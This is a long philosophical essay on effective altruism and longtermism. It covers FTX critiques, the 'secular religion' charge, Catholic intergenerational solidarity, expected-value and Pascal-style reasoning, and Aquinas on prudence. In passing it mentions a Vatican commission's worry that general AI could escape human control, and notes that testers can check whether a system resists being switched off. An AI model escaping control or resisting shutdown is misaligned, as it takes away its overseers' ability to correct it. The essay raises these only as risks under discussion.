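An essay in Public Discourse, a conservative online journal, makes a subtler objection. Its author commends effective altruists for their good stewardship and their concern for later generations, but argues that utilitarianism "can't always discern when the means or motives for doing good have become corrupt". This danger is real, because a man who plans to give away billions can excuse almost anything he does to earn them, and he may be the last to notice when he no longer intends to give the money away.

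Dualta Roughneen blames the habit of quantifying. His article in The European Conservative, *Cryptocurrency, Peter Singer, and Catholic Social Teaching*, discusses *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, alongside Leo XIV's *Dilexi te*. He takes from Lewis's book that Bankman-Fried cared less about doing good than about the idea of capturing it in speculative probabilities, and so was unaffected by the lives he destroyed. Roughneen doesn't discuss longtermism, and he is also frustrated with Leo, who in his view gives Catholics little practical guidance on how to help the poor. Giving such guidance is effective altruists' greatest strength. But Roughneen closes with Leo's defence of almsgiving as a way of "touching the suffering flesh of the poor", and a donor who sees only totals does miss that contact.

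Bankman-Fried's own lawyer gave these critics some support when he told the court that his client made decisions with "math in his head", not malice in his heart. The prosecutor replied that this was troubling, because it meant Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the math justified it. Someone who regards a crime as a reasonable bet that lost has no reason to regret the decision, though he has reason to regret the result.

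It's much harder to show that expected-value ethics made Bankman-Fried behave as he did. The theory may attract people who already think in numbers, and Kaplan himself attributed the gambling to Bankman-Fried's "nature". To show that the theory corrupts people, a critic would need evidence that financiers who believe in it commit fraud more often than financiers who don't, and a single case can't provide that.

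The critics also have to decide whether Bankman-Fried was sincere. Harmsen says both that long-term moral goals led him astray and that he kept much of the money for himself. Kaplan rejected the altruistic account, saying that Bankman-Fried had wanted to be "a hugely political influence in his country" (Fortune, 2024), and the appeals court said he had used FTX as a "personal piggy bank". After the collapse, he told a journalist that his support for regulation had been mostly public relations. If his ethics were public relations too, he was an ordinary thief, and we can learn very little about expected-value reasoning from his crime.

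### Did he neglect the people near him?

Harmsen asks in Christianity Today whether the Good Samaritan stopped to consider if caring for the beaten man was the most effective use of his time and money. By effective altruists' standards, she adds, it makes no sense to leave 99 people to save one. Stonestreet and Baer (2023), in *Effective Compassion vs. Effective Altruism*, similarly write that nobody can adequately measure compassion "only in totals". Roughneen appeals to the order of love and thinks we would become "disconnected automatons" if we gave up our attachments to particular people for cosmopolitan responsibilities.

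These are reasonable objections to a donor who neglects his own children, but they don't explain what was wrong at FTX. Bankman-Fried's customers were mostly strangers to him, and he owed them their money because it was theirs and he had promised to keep it safe. Someone who thinks distance never affects what we owe people can condemn the theft as firmly as Aquinas would.

Roughneen also argues that if everybody earned money to pay for doctors, nobody would become one. That is true, but the advice to earn and give was meant for one more graduate in a world that already has many doctors. If doctors became scarce, the same calculation would favor going to medical school.

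### Frauds in churches, and the case for boards

Churches have had financial scandals too. An essay on FTX in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, mentions Pope Francis's efforts to untangle decades of corruption in the Vatican's finances. Few people conclude from such scandals that Catholic ethics permits embezzlement. A Catholic can reply that a cardinal who steals is breaking his church's rules, whereas Bankman-Fried may have been following his own ethical principles. But effective altruists who accept side-constraints can say that he violated those constraints.

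The *Commonweal* essayist criticises longtermism directly and draws a lesson about power that doesn't depend on why Bankman-Fried stole. When John D. Rockefeller set up his foundation in 1913, he almost immediately handed its decisions to an independent board. The Future Fund relied on a very small circle of people and approved some grants of over a million dollars within two weeks. The essayist distrusts the longtermist hope that a few visionaries can permanently set humanity's values by building them into AI, and prefers schools, governments, churches and charities with boards, because later generations can correct these institutions.

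Some people inside effective altruism had similar worries before the collapse. In September 2022 a critic writing as Sven Rone warned that relying on ultra-wealthy donors such as Bankman-Fried conflicted with the movement's standards of critical thought (Carmichael 2023, *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*). Harmsen cites a report in *Time* that MacAskill and other leaders ignored repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried. If that report is right, people who specialised in estimating risks badly underestimated the risk from a donor who was close to them and paid their grants. This is a better reason to insist on audits and independent boards than to reject expected-value ethics. The double-or-nothing bet is the more serious objection to expected value as a complete guide to action, and it doesn't depend on FTX's collapse.

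After the collapse, a major donor to the movement wrote, in a message that the *Public Discourse* essay quotes, that effective altruists probably need to act "a little more like deontologists and virtue ethicists", meaning people who follow moral rules and cultivate good character. How much protection that offers depends on why they follow the rules. People who are honest only because dishonesty usually does more harm than good have no objection to the thief with a 39% chance of being found out.

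## Is longtermism a secular religion?

Eschatology is the branch of theology about the last things, which for Christians include death, judgement and Christ's return. Some critics say longtermists have an eschatology too, in which advanced AI brings either extinction or paradise. Popes and Vatican theologians have given warnings that sound similar, but they were writing about other targets, so applying their warnings to longtermism is an inference.

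### The end, the survivors and the stars

The best-known version of the charge comes from the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres likened longtermism to a secular religion that worships "future value". Torres recalls in the New Statesman that they had lost their Christian faith by the early 2000s and discovered longtermism a few years later. It seemed to give a science-based answer to questions such as whether humanity is destined for extinction.

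Stories about the end of the world usually begin with a time of great danger, and many longtermists think we are living in one. Torres cites Toby Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe from superintelligent machines at one in ten and from climate change at one in a thousand. In the Hebrew prophets, a remnant survives the disaster and carries on God's promise. Nick Bostrom gives survivors a similar role when he calls the collapse of civilisation "a potentially recoverable setback". In the longtermist paradise that follows, a friendly superintelligence protects humanity from most other dangers, and our descendants spread through the universe until 10⁵⁸ or more conscious beings are living in computer simulations.

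Believers also make sacrifices for paradise, and Torres fears that longtermists will sacrifice other people. Bostrom warned against wasting money on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". In a 2013 dissertation, Nick Beckstead found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more.

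The remnant is the weakest part of the comparison, because God chooses the prophets' remnant, whereas longtermists choose nobody and would much rather everyone survived. The comparison with sacrifice is more accurate, since Beckstead's argument does rank living people by their usefulness to the future. The writer Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that large effective altruist funders pay for work that helps people alive now as well as work for future people. Brennan adds that Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, asks for much larger sacrifices.

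In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extended the charge to a "bundle" of beliefs they named TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon, and rationalists belong to a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" with room for a "clash of eschatologies". On this view, the people who want to speed AI up and the people who want to stop it disagree within the same secular religion.

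The Christian writer Gene Veith makes the same charge in Patheos' *TESCREAL* (2026). He adds that the bundle contains a doctrine of salvation, in which clever people with the right technology save themselves and the world, and so take God's place.

Brennan accepts that people who disagree about AI often share assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both expect AI to shape the future and minds descended from ours to spread across the stars. But plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism, and the resemblance to heaven comes mostly from those two beliefs. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate requires only ordinary people living on Earth, not a paradise.

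### Catholic warnings about false hope

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (paragraphs 675–677) teaches that before Christ returns, a great deception will offer people an apparent solution to their problems if they abandon the truth. It says this deception already takes shape whenever people claim to fulfil within history a hope that only God can fulfil beyond it. It especially condemns the political form of this claim, "secular messianism". It adds that the kingdom of God will not come through the church's gradual triumph either.

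In *Spe Salvi*, his encyclical on hope, Benedict XVI (2007) explains how he thinks such hopes arose. Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher, expected experiments to win back the dominion over nature that humanity had lost through original sin. People began to look to science for the redemption they had once expected from Christ. The French revolutionaries then looked to reason and freedom, and Marx to politics. Marx explained how to overthrow the old order but not how people should live afterwards, because he assumed that a just economy would put everything else right. Benedict says Marx forgot that people remain free to do evil.

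Benedict also gives an argument that an atheist can assess. Technical knowledge accumulates, but each generation has to make its moral choices anew and can reject what earlier generations learned. So anyone who promises a better world that will last for ever is making a false promise. Institutions that could irrevocably guarantee a good world would take away people's freedom, and so would not be good.

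This is a serious objection to anyone who hopes to build the right values into a superintelligence and leave it in charge. It has less force against people who only want to prevent extinction, because a humanity that survives remains free to choose badly. Benedict himself says that science can destroy mankind unless forces outside science steer it.

His argument does suggest that longtermists' numbers may be too large. Riedener's 10¹⁷ future people will exist only if humanity lasts another billion years. If people remain capable of great evil, each later century may bring new dangers. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% a century, humanity will last about another 100 centuries on average, and with 10 billion people in each, the future will contain about 10¹² people. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save 10,000 lives in expectation instead of a billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's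 other assumptions, $100 million spent on AI safety would still save a million lives in expectation, 40 times as many as the same money spent on bednets, if we count people who would otherwise never be born.

Longtermists can answer that people spread across many planets would be hard to wipe out, however badly they behaved. Bostrom also expects a friendly superintelligence to reduce the other dangers that people create. But without some such protection, the calculation would not produce its enormous totals. It therefore assumes a long, safe age after the crisis, which is the part of longtermism that most resembles the Christian millennium.

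Leo XIV warns about "necessary sacrifices" in paragraphs 115–117 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he also rejects the idea that technology can save people from the human condition. He names transhumanism and posthumanism there, not longtermism. When the encyclical appeared, Cardinal Fernandez (2026) described forms of transhumanism that promise "a life in paradise" through future devices, and said that these delight people at first but soon leave them feeling empty.

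The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which the Vatican published in March 2026, doesn't name longtermism either. The commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, cites Bostrom twice, both times for his writings on transhumanism. It fears that humanity will be divided into a technically enhanced group that lives for ever and a "primitive" one doomed to extinction. That division fits the idea of a saved remnant much better than anything in longtermism does. The commission contrasts the Christian hope that God will let people share in his life with transhumanists' attempt to make themselves gods.

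The commission comes closest to addressing longtermism when it says that transhumanist dreams may be a "mass distraction" and divert resources from people who are suffering now. Critics make the same complaint about AI safety funding. But the commission also worries that a future general AI could escape human control, so it can hardly regard all concern about advanced AI as a distraction.

*Almost a Blasphemy* (2026), an essay in Catholic Outlook, suggests that the commission may underestimate how religious Silicon Valley's ideas are. Some believers await superintelligence anxiously and "optimize" their daily habits as monks once did. Some fear a future AI "basilisk" that will resurrect people who did too little to help create it and punish them forever. This punishment closely resembles hell, but the basilisk is not part of Greaves and MacAskill's argument, and people can fund AI safety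 without having heard of it.

### Ancestry, resemblance and truth

Critics who call longtermism a secular religion can mean that it descends from Christianity, that it has the same structure as Christianity, or that it is false. They often argue for one of these claims and leave readers to infer another.

Historians have long disputed whether secular ideas like these descend from religious ones. In *Current Affairs*, Torres quotes the historian Thomas Moynihan's phrase "secularised doctrine of salvation". In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan agrees that ideas about AI have religious echoes. Late medieval theologians, for example, distinguished what God could do with unlimited power from what he does within the moral order. AI researchers now ask whether a hugely powerful system would be "aligned" with human interests.

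According to Moynihan, the philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress is only Christian eschatology in secular form, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress developed because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, and people came to believe that they made their own history. But Christianity had taught them to expect answers about history's final purpose, and they looked to the idea of progress for them. If Blumenberg is right, longtermists have inherited questions about history's purpose from Christianity, but not necessarily its answers.

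Other critics propose different origins. The International Theological Commission recommends a study of the influence of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who expected a new age of the Holy Spirit within history. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, presents a paper in which Gebru and Torres trace the race to build general AI to eugenics.

Even if all these histories are correct, they don't show how likely AI is to kill everyone or whether it is good to create more people. In Benedict's own example, Bacon hoped that experiments would undo part of the Fall, but his religious motive is no reason to doubt the results of experiments.

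Longtermism's resemblance to religion does not show that it is wrong, any more than descent from religion would. The Social Science Research Council describes an apocalyptic story as moving from crisis to rescue to utopia. Its secular example of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found a real asteroid heading for Earth, their warnings would fit the same pattern, and it would be foolish to ignore them for that reason.

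The resemblance is also less close than it looks. Moynihan points out that in a religious apocalypse the moral order triumphs and the righteous ultimately have nothing to fear, whereas extinction leaves nobody to care about right and wrong. He concludes that religious echoes should make people more careful about how they describe AI risk, but do not show that the risk is unreal.

*Almost a Blasphemy* skips this step. The essayist says the danger is that people might come to believe AI can or should replace or surpass humanity, not that it might actually do so. The claim that AI itself is not the danger is a prediction about technology, and an account of Silicon Valley's spiritual life does not support it.

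### What the comparison may still reveal

If people adopt a belief because it answers a religious need, their holding it is weaker evidence that it is true. Some experts who have estimated the risk of AI catastrophe may have entered the field because they were already drawn to apocalyptic ideas. That would be a reason to trust their estimates less, but it wouldn't show what the right figure is.

How much such a bias would matter depends on whether one counts future people as well as living ones. If the risk is 1%, and Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions hold, money spent on AI safety saves four times as many living people as the same money spent on bednets, so if the true risk is below 0.25%, bednets save more. Someone who also counts 10¹⁴ future people would prefer AI safety even if the true risk were thousands of times lower than 1%. So people who worry about AI for the sake of the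 living have the most reason to investigate this bias.

Torres also says that three colleagues withdrew from joint work under pressure from longtermists after Torres published a critique, and that others have described intimidation. Brennan condemns the death threats Torres has received, but says that harassment is common across the internet and that no thinker in the movement supports it. That is a fair answer about the threats, but the alleged pressure on colleagues is harder to assess because Torres doesn't name them. Such pressure would be a fault in the movement even if longtermism were true, and if critics suffer for speaking out, outsiders should be slower to treat agreement among longtermists as evidence.

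Members of the movement have raised similar worries about evidence. *Longtermism seems like a religion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that religions often make claims nobody can disprove, but says that longtermism also deserves criticism on academic grounds. One reader of the post thought that untestable predictions and overwhelming stakes together encourage fanaticism in a way that climate activism does not.

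This criticism applies much more to some claims than to others. Nobody alive today will find out whether 10²⁴ people eventually exist. But as Brennan notes, people who worry about AI mostly expect very powerful systems well before 2100. Testers can also already check whether a system resists attempts to switch it off. If powerful AI arrives and does no harm, the people who worried about it can still avoid admitting error by crediting their own safety work, so they ought to say in advance which results would lower their estimates of the risk.

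Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is about facts, since anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within 30 years would put it ahead of climate change. That is only partly right. Bostrom called the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Someone could accept all of his factual claims and still reject that perspective.

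### When believers use "religion" as an insult

Brennan sees nothing sinister in atheists who look for purpose in improving the world, as the signatories of the *Humanist Manifesto* did in 1933. Brennan is "all for religion" if working together for a better world is enough to make something a religion.

Christians have even less reason to use "religion" as a criticism of longtermism. They too believe in a final crisis, salvation and a boundless future, and they honour martyrs who died for it. If that pattern discredited longtermism, it would discredit Christianity too.

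A believer can consistently charge instead that longtermists put their hope in the wrong thing. The commission makes this charge when it contrasts God's gift with self-deification, and it is why *Almost a Blasphemy* refers to heresies. But the charge will persuade only people who already think there is a God to hope in. It also applies to an attitude, not a policy. A doctor can vaccinate children without expecting vaccines to redeem the world, and a government can regulate AI companies without expecting regulation to redeem it.

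Benedict admits that modern Christians have largely restricted their attention to the individual and his salvation, and have failed to recognise the greatness of their task. People who wanted to know where humanity as a whole was going, as Torres did, may have looked elsewhere partly for that reason.

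## What do we owe future generations if we do not add up their welfare?

Since the 1960s, popes have taught that people owe something to future generations, a duty they now call intergenerational solidarity. They base this duty on what each generation has received, and do not estimate how much happiness the future could contain. They were writing about development, the environment and technology, and none of them mentions longtermism, so it is an inference to treat this duty as an alternative to longtermism.

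### A loan that each generation passes on

In *Populorum Progressio* (paragraph 17), an encyclical on the development of poor countries, Paul VI (1967) argued that we are the heirs of earlier generations and benefit from the work of our contemporaries, so we have obligations to everyone, including those who will later "increase the human family". The Vatican's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (467) repeats this in its chapter on safeguarding the environment and applies it to states as well as individuals. In *Caritas in veritate* (48–50), Benedict XVI (2009) called the environment God's gift to everyone. He said we have a grave duty to hand on the earth in a condition that lets later generations live in it worthily and "continue to cultivate it".

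In *Laudato si'* (159–162), Francis (2015) called intergenerational solidarity "a basic question of justice", because the world also belongs to those who will follow us. He quoted the Portuguese bishops, who said that the environment is on loan to each generation, which must then hand it on. He also said that we can no longer view reality in a "purely utilitarian way", by which he meant gearing everything to our own benefit. That line is a weak objection to longtermism, because longtermists don't recommend doing so.

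In *Magnifica Humanitas* (65, 76 and 83–84), Leo XIV extends the duty to digital infrastructure and AI. The Compendium (477) had already made a similar extension to biotechnology, telling scientists that the material they work on belongs to humanity's patrimony and is meant for future generations too.

Paul VI's argument has a gap. If your grandmother leaves you her house, you may owe her thanks, but it doesn't follow that you owe the house to your own grandchildren. It would follow if she had held the house in trust for the whole family, and Catholics believe something like this about the earth. According to the doctrine of the universal destination of goods, God meant the earth for the use of all human beings, and property rights are subordinate to that purpose. Paul VI quotes Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop, who told the rich that what they gave to a poor man was already his. In *Our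 Common Home belongs to all Generations* (2021), the theologian Emmanuel Agius applies the same doctrine across time. If the earth belongs to every generation, a generation that uses it up is taking other people's property.

Agius also likes the saying that we borrow the earth from our children, which is harder to defend because people who don't exist yet can't lend anything. The Portuguese bishops avoid this problem because for a believer the lender is God. An atheist could say instead that nobody made the earth, so no generation has a better claim to it than the next. This argument works well for rivers but less well for things people have made, such as AI systems, although companies train those systems on centuries of other people's writing.

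### Is a larger future a better one?

Anyone who puts 10¹⁷ lives into the calculation treats each additional good life as a gain. *Effective Altruists Need Not Be Pronatalist Longtermists* (2024), a direct secular criticism of longtermism, says that MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that we should make sure the future is very well populated, assuming it will be more good than bad. The paper replies that effective altruists can concentrate on preventing serious harm to the generations that will actually exist.

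Paul VI lets parents decide how many children to have, though they must consider the children they already have and their community (37). If parents may stop at two for the sake of those two, they have no duty to create as many happy people as possible. The popes don't oppose large populations, however. Benedict says there is room for everyone on the earth, and the Compendium calls population growth "fully compatible" with development (483).

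Wygnański comes closer to the longtermists. In *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, he recalls God's promise to give Abraham as many descendants as there are stars. Astronomers now know of at least two trillion galaxies, and he wonders whether the promise might be literally true. He looks forward to trillions of descendants, with saints, music and kinds of prayer that nobody can yet imagine. He plainly thinks it would be a great loss if they never lived, though he doesn't add up their welfare.

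There is also a philosophical argument for counting possible future people, which John Broome has discussed at length. Suppose adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. A couple could have a child now who would have a good life, or wait and have a different child with an even better one. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, the two options must be equally good. But the second is surely better. The way to avoid this contradiction is to deny that "neither better nor worse" means "equal". There may be no precise ranking of having a child against having none, even though having one possible child is better than having another. A critic who accepts this can say only that creating 10¹⁷ people isn't clearly better than not creating them, not that it is worth nothing.

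Adding up welfare has its own problem, because it can rank a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent. If an excellent life scores 100 and a life barely worth living scores 0.001, then 10 billion excellent lives total 10¹², while 10¹⁷ lives barely worth living total 10¹⁴, which makes the second world a hundred times better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and philosophers have not agreed on how to avoid it.

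### How strong the duty is, how far it reaches and what it costs

In an expected-value calculation, going from 10 billion future people to 10¹⁷ makes the case for protecting them ten million times stronger. A debt to future generations doesn't get stronger with the number of people who might conceivably exist. If you have borrowed a farming cooperative's tractor, you aren't more obliged to return it because the cooperative may one day have more members. Numbers do still affect what solidarity requires. Ten billion people need more clean water than one billion, and it is worse to poison a city's reservoir than a farmer's well.

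It is uncertain how far ahead the popes are looking. Agius finds the word "future" 29 times in *Laudato si'* and thinks Francis means the very distant future, which the theologian Richard Miller calls the "deep future". Agius admits that the wording is sometimes ambiguous, since Francis also speaks of "this century" and of "children who are now growing up". Benedict's phrase "continue to cultivate it" suggests that each generation must leave the earth fit for the next to use and hand on in turn. Such a duty would have no final date, but it would not require anyone to picture life in the year 1,000,000. Burying nuclear waste in drums that will leak in 5,000 years would violate this duty even if our great-grandchildren never noticed.

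Strong longtermists ask where a dollar does the most good for the far future. Benedict asks that people who use up shared resources bear the full cost, instead of leaving it to other peoples or later generations. He did not discuss AI, but his rule would make AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause, or insure against it. It wouldn't require a donor to choose AI safety over bednets. Francis asks people to think of the poor of the future, but also of the poor alive now, who have short lives and "cannot keep on waiting". Agius regards the two groups as allies, because the same short-sighted decisions hurt both. That is often true of pollution, but a government with only $100 million may still have to choose which group to help.

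### Ten billion lives or a gamble for 10¹⁷

Suppose governments can either keep AI under strict limits, which guarantees good lives for the 10 billion people of the next generation, or let a company build a superintelligence to settle space. If the superintelligence succeeds, 10¹⁷ people will have good lives. If it fails, the 10 billion will live in misery and have no descendants. For now, this example leaves out anyone born later under the limits.

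If *p* is the chance of success and a miserable life is as bad as a good life is good, the limits are worth 10¹⁰ and the gamble is worth *p* × 10¹⁷ − (1 − *p*) × 10¹⁰. The gamble is worth more than the limits whenever *p* exceeds about one in five million. At one in a million, it is worth about 9 × 10¹⁰, nine times as much as the limits, although it will almost certainly ruin the next generation.

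Under a duty of solidarity, that gamble is wrong. A guardian who stakes a child's inheritance on a million-to-one bet has betrayed the child, even if he wins and even if he meant to share the winnings with many others. Greaves and MacAskill might also refuse the gamble, given their doubts about tiny probabilities, but they would have to depart from expected value to do so.

The comparison with a guardian is less helpful if the chance of success is 99%. Guardians may put a child's money into shares, and parents may take their children on a dangerous journey to a better country. None of the popes says how much risk to the inheritance is too much, so we cannot clearly tell from solidarity whether such a risk is acceptable.

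If the limits would allow humanity to continue, longtermists would count those later generations as well. If 10¹⁶ people would eventually live under the limits, longtermists would favor the gamble only if its chance of success were better than one in ten. And if the limits gave the 10 billion good lives by using up everything their children would need, the limits would violate Benedict's rule too. So solidarity and longtermism conflict most sharply when protecting the next generation means giving up a much larger future.

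### People who owe their existence to the damage

Parfit raised a problem for any duty based on harm to future people. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations they change who exists. *Eigenism* (2026), a secular work on ethics for humans and AI, discusses the problem using a choice in which one option is a slower, less exciting policy that preserves the institutions later prosperity depends on. A country that rejected such a policy and rushed to automate its government might leave its people in 2200 with courts and schools that barely work. Those people would never have been born if the country had gone slowly, so if their lives are still worth living, the rush has not made any of them worse off.

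This is called the non-identity problem, and it is most awkward for critics who hold a person-affecting view. Their principle implies that never creating 10¹⁷ people wrongs nobody, but it also seems to excuse the country for rushing. Longtermists can still call the rush worse, because the people of 2200 would have been better off under the slower policy, whoever they were.

Intergenerational solidarity can also cope with this problem if our obligations are to whoever comes next. Suppose a will leaves a house to whoever is vicar of a parish in 2100. The executor lets the roof fall in, which puts off the leading candidates, so the job goes to someone who would not otherwise have got it. She can still complain that she was entitled to a house with a roof. In an earlier article, Agius writes of a right of future generations to use the earth's resources, and people could likewise hold that right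 simply because they belong to a later generation. Someone may object that people who are glad to be alive would waive the right, but nobody has asked them, and being glad about the result of a wrong is different from having agreed to it.

*Eigenism* gives a different answer, that we care about the future because it continues our own pattern, so we can harm it without harming any particular person. Francis's reason doesn't depend on a victim either. He says that "what is at stake is our own dignity", so a generation that wrecks the earth disgraces itself, whoever is born afterwards. Critics of longtermism can also accept that, when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those people are worse off, without agreeing that it is better for more people to live.

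### Must anyone come after us?

Owing a debt to our successors doesn't obviously mean that we must have any. If every couple on earth freely decided not to have children, and the last generation died peacefully, leaving the rivers clean and the libraries in order, nobody would have lost an inheritance. Paul VI's respect for parents' choices also makes it hard to say that any particular couple would have done wrong.

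The popes assume that people will follow us, and Benedict says that the church must "above all protect mankind from self-destruction". A believer can argue that God gave the earth to the whole human race, and that ending the race defeats his purpose even if it wrongs no future person. Natural law theorists can add that preserving the species is itself a natural end. Both arguments rely on something other than the claims of future people, so solidarity alone doesn't explain why ending the human race would be wrong.

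The gap is narrower than it looks for AI, because an AI catastrophe would kill people who already exist rather than end humanity peacefully. Many of them would be children, who could no longer use the earth they received from their parents or pass it on. We can condemn that on grounds of solidarity without counting people who are never born.

Solidarity with future generations is much less helpful as a guide to small risks. Agius lists questions that *Laudato si'* raises without clearly answering, including whose interests come first when harm to the living is foreseeable and harm to later people is less certain. Francis says that we can no longer meet doomsday predictions "with irony or disdain", and he adds a rule of precaution (186), but he was writing about environmental damage that had already begun. A trustee who never insured the family house would be negligent, but how much insurance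 to buy depends on the chance of a fire and the price of the policy, and the duty of trusteeship doesn't supply those figures. A 1% risk of losing everything clearly calls for action, but solidarity gives no way to decide whether reducing such a risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth $100 million.

Leo suggests a limit on what any generation is responsible for. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (213) he quotes the wizard Gandalf from J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, who says that our part is to help in the time we live in. Gandalf wants those who live after to have "clean earth to till", and adds that their weather "is not ours to rule". On this view, we should remove the dangers we can see and leave later generations to govern themselves. That counts against trying to settle humanity's values for the next million years, whether by law or by building them into a superintelligence.

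But Gandalf's line doesn't excuse ignoring AI risk. He is urging his allies to march on an enemy they can't defeat in battle, in the slim hope of preventing a lasting tyranny. And since Tolkien wrote, people have begun to change the weather. Agius observes that modern technology lets us affect people in the distant future, so if our duties are limited by what we can do, they grow as our power grows. If a company can build a system that might kill everyone, that system is among the evils of its own time.

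## How can one decide under uncertainty without maximizing expected value?

Expected value, unlike solidarity, always gives an answer about small risks, even when the probability is far too small to measure, but some of those answers are very hard to accept. Catholics have other sources to draw on when deciding under uncertainty, including Aquinas's account of prudence, the precautionary principle and an old dispute about how to act when you aren't sure what is right. Leo XIV applies the language of prudence to AI, but none of these sources mentions longtermism, so any argument from them against it is an inference.

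### Pascal's wager and the man in the alley

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that you should bet on God's existence even though nobody can prove it. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, while what they give up in this life is finite. So if *p* is the probability that God exists, betting on God is worth *p* × ∞ plus something finite, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. Betting against God is worth only a finite amount. Pascal thought nobody could decline to bet, because living without faith amounts to betting against God.

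The philosopher Ian Hacking called Pascal's wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*. Longtermists therefore inherited both part of their method and the idea of infinite stakes from Pascal, a Christian who was trying to convert gamblers.

The wager is awkward for a longtermist who maximizes expected value. If she gives heaven any probability above zero, helping one person get there has infinite expected value, while Riedener's 10¹⁷ future lives have only finite value. She would seem bound to pay for missionaries before AI safety. She could set the probability at exactly zero, but few atheists are that certain. She could also refuse to give a precise probability. Hájek and Jackson examine this option in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, but she would then need a reason to give precise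 probabilities for the far future.

As in the example of the doctor with three medicines, an infinite value also makes every option equally good, because even someone who ignores Pascal's wager has some chance of ending up a believer. The longtermist then doesn't have to fund missionaries, but she has no reason to choose anything else either. The obvious fix is to prefer whichever option gives the better chance of an infinite reward. She should then fund missionaries after all, unless preventing extinction would lead to more people reaching salvation in the end. A Christian who uses the wager to win converts can hardly object in principle when longtermists multiply small probabilities by enormous stakes.

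The problem also arises with finite payoffs. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he has magic powers and will give Pascal 10¹⁸ extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁶ that this is true. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. In Yudkowsky's original version, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars.

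*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the mugging to a pub, where a stranger asks for a pint. He claims no magical powers, but appeals to the size of humanity's future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. On Riedener's figures, buying the pint would be as valuable as saving ten lives if it made extinction less likely by 10⁻¹⁶.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that working on causes where one person will probably make no difference is no stranger than voting, since one vote almost never decides an election. This is a fair defence of a whole society's spending on AI safety, but a weaker defence of a single donor's spending, which is far less likely to make a difference. A voter can also estimate her chances from earlier elections, while the donor has no similar evidence.

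### Is it unreasonable to refuse the gamble?

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if, for any certain good, it prefers a tiny chance of some large enough prize. Most people would like to reject fanaticism, but the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that doing so has unwelcome consequences. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Many people would take the chance. Now suppose someone keeps offering to multiply the number saved by ten in return for lowering the probability by a hundredth of its current value. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 of them you have given up saving 1,000 people for certain in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving vastly more. To avoid this, you must either refuse a vastly bigger prize at some point because it is very slightly less likely, or deny that a series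 of improvements has to end in something better.

The simplest alternative to maximizing expected value is to ignore probabilities below some limit. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, which he thought a healthy man that age would disregard. A 1% risk of AI catastrophe is far above this limit. But on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $100 million on AI safety lowers the risk by only one in a million, so a government deciding whether to spend it could ignore the benefit. A hundred governments spending the same amount would together lower the risk by one in 10,000, which reaches the limit. Whether the benefit counts would then depend on whether we consider the governments separately or together, which seems absurd.

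This doesn't make the mugger's offer any more attractive, but it shows that people who reject fanaticism also have to accept something odd.

### Aquinas on prudence

In *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas defines prudence as "right reason applied to action". He thinks we need it wherever no fixed method leads to the goal. A logician can follow rules to a conclusion, but doctors and navigators have to consider what to do in each case.

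The three acts of prudence are taking counsel (inquiring into the possible ways to reach the goal), judging what the inquiry has found, and command (putting the judgement into practice). Aquinas considers command the most important, so a minister who correctly decides that an AI system is too dangerous and then does nothing has failed in prudence. Aquinas also repeats Aristotle's advice to take counsel slowly but act on it quickly. Prudence selects means and doesn't set the ends of moral life, so it can't determine whether creating 10¹⁷ happy people is worth aiming at.

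Aquinas lists eight parts of prudence: memory, understanding, docility, shrewdness, reason, foresight, circumspection and caution. He considers foresight the chief part, because it directs what we do now towards something distant. He uses "docility" to mean willingness to learn from others. Practical matters vary endlessly and no one person can consider them all, so even learned people need advice, especially from those with long experience.

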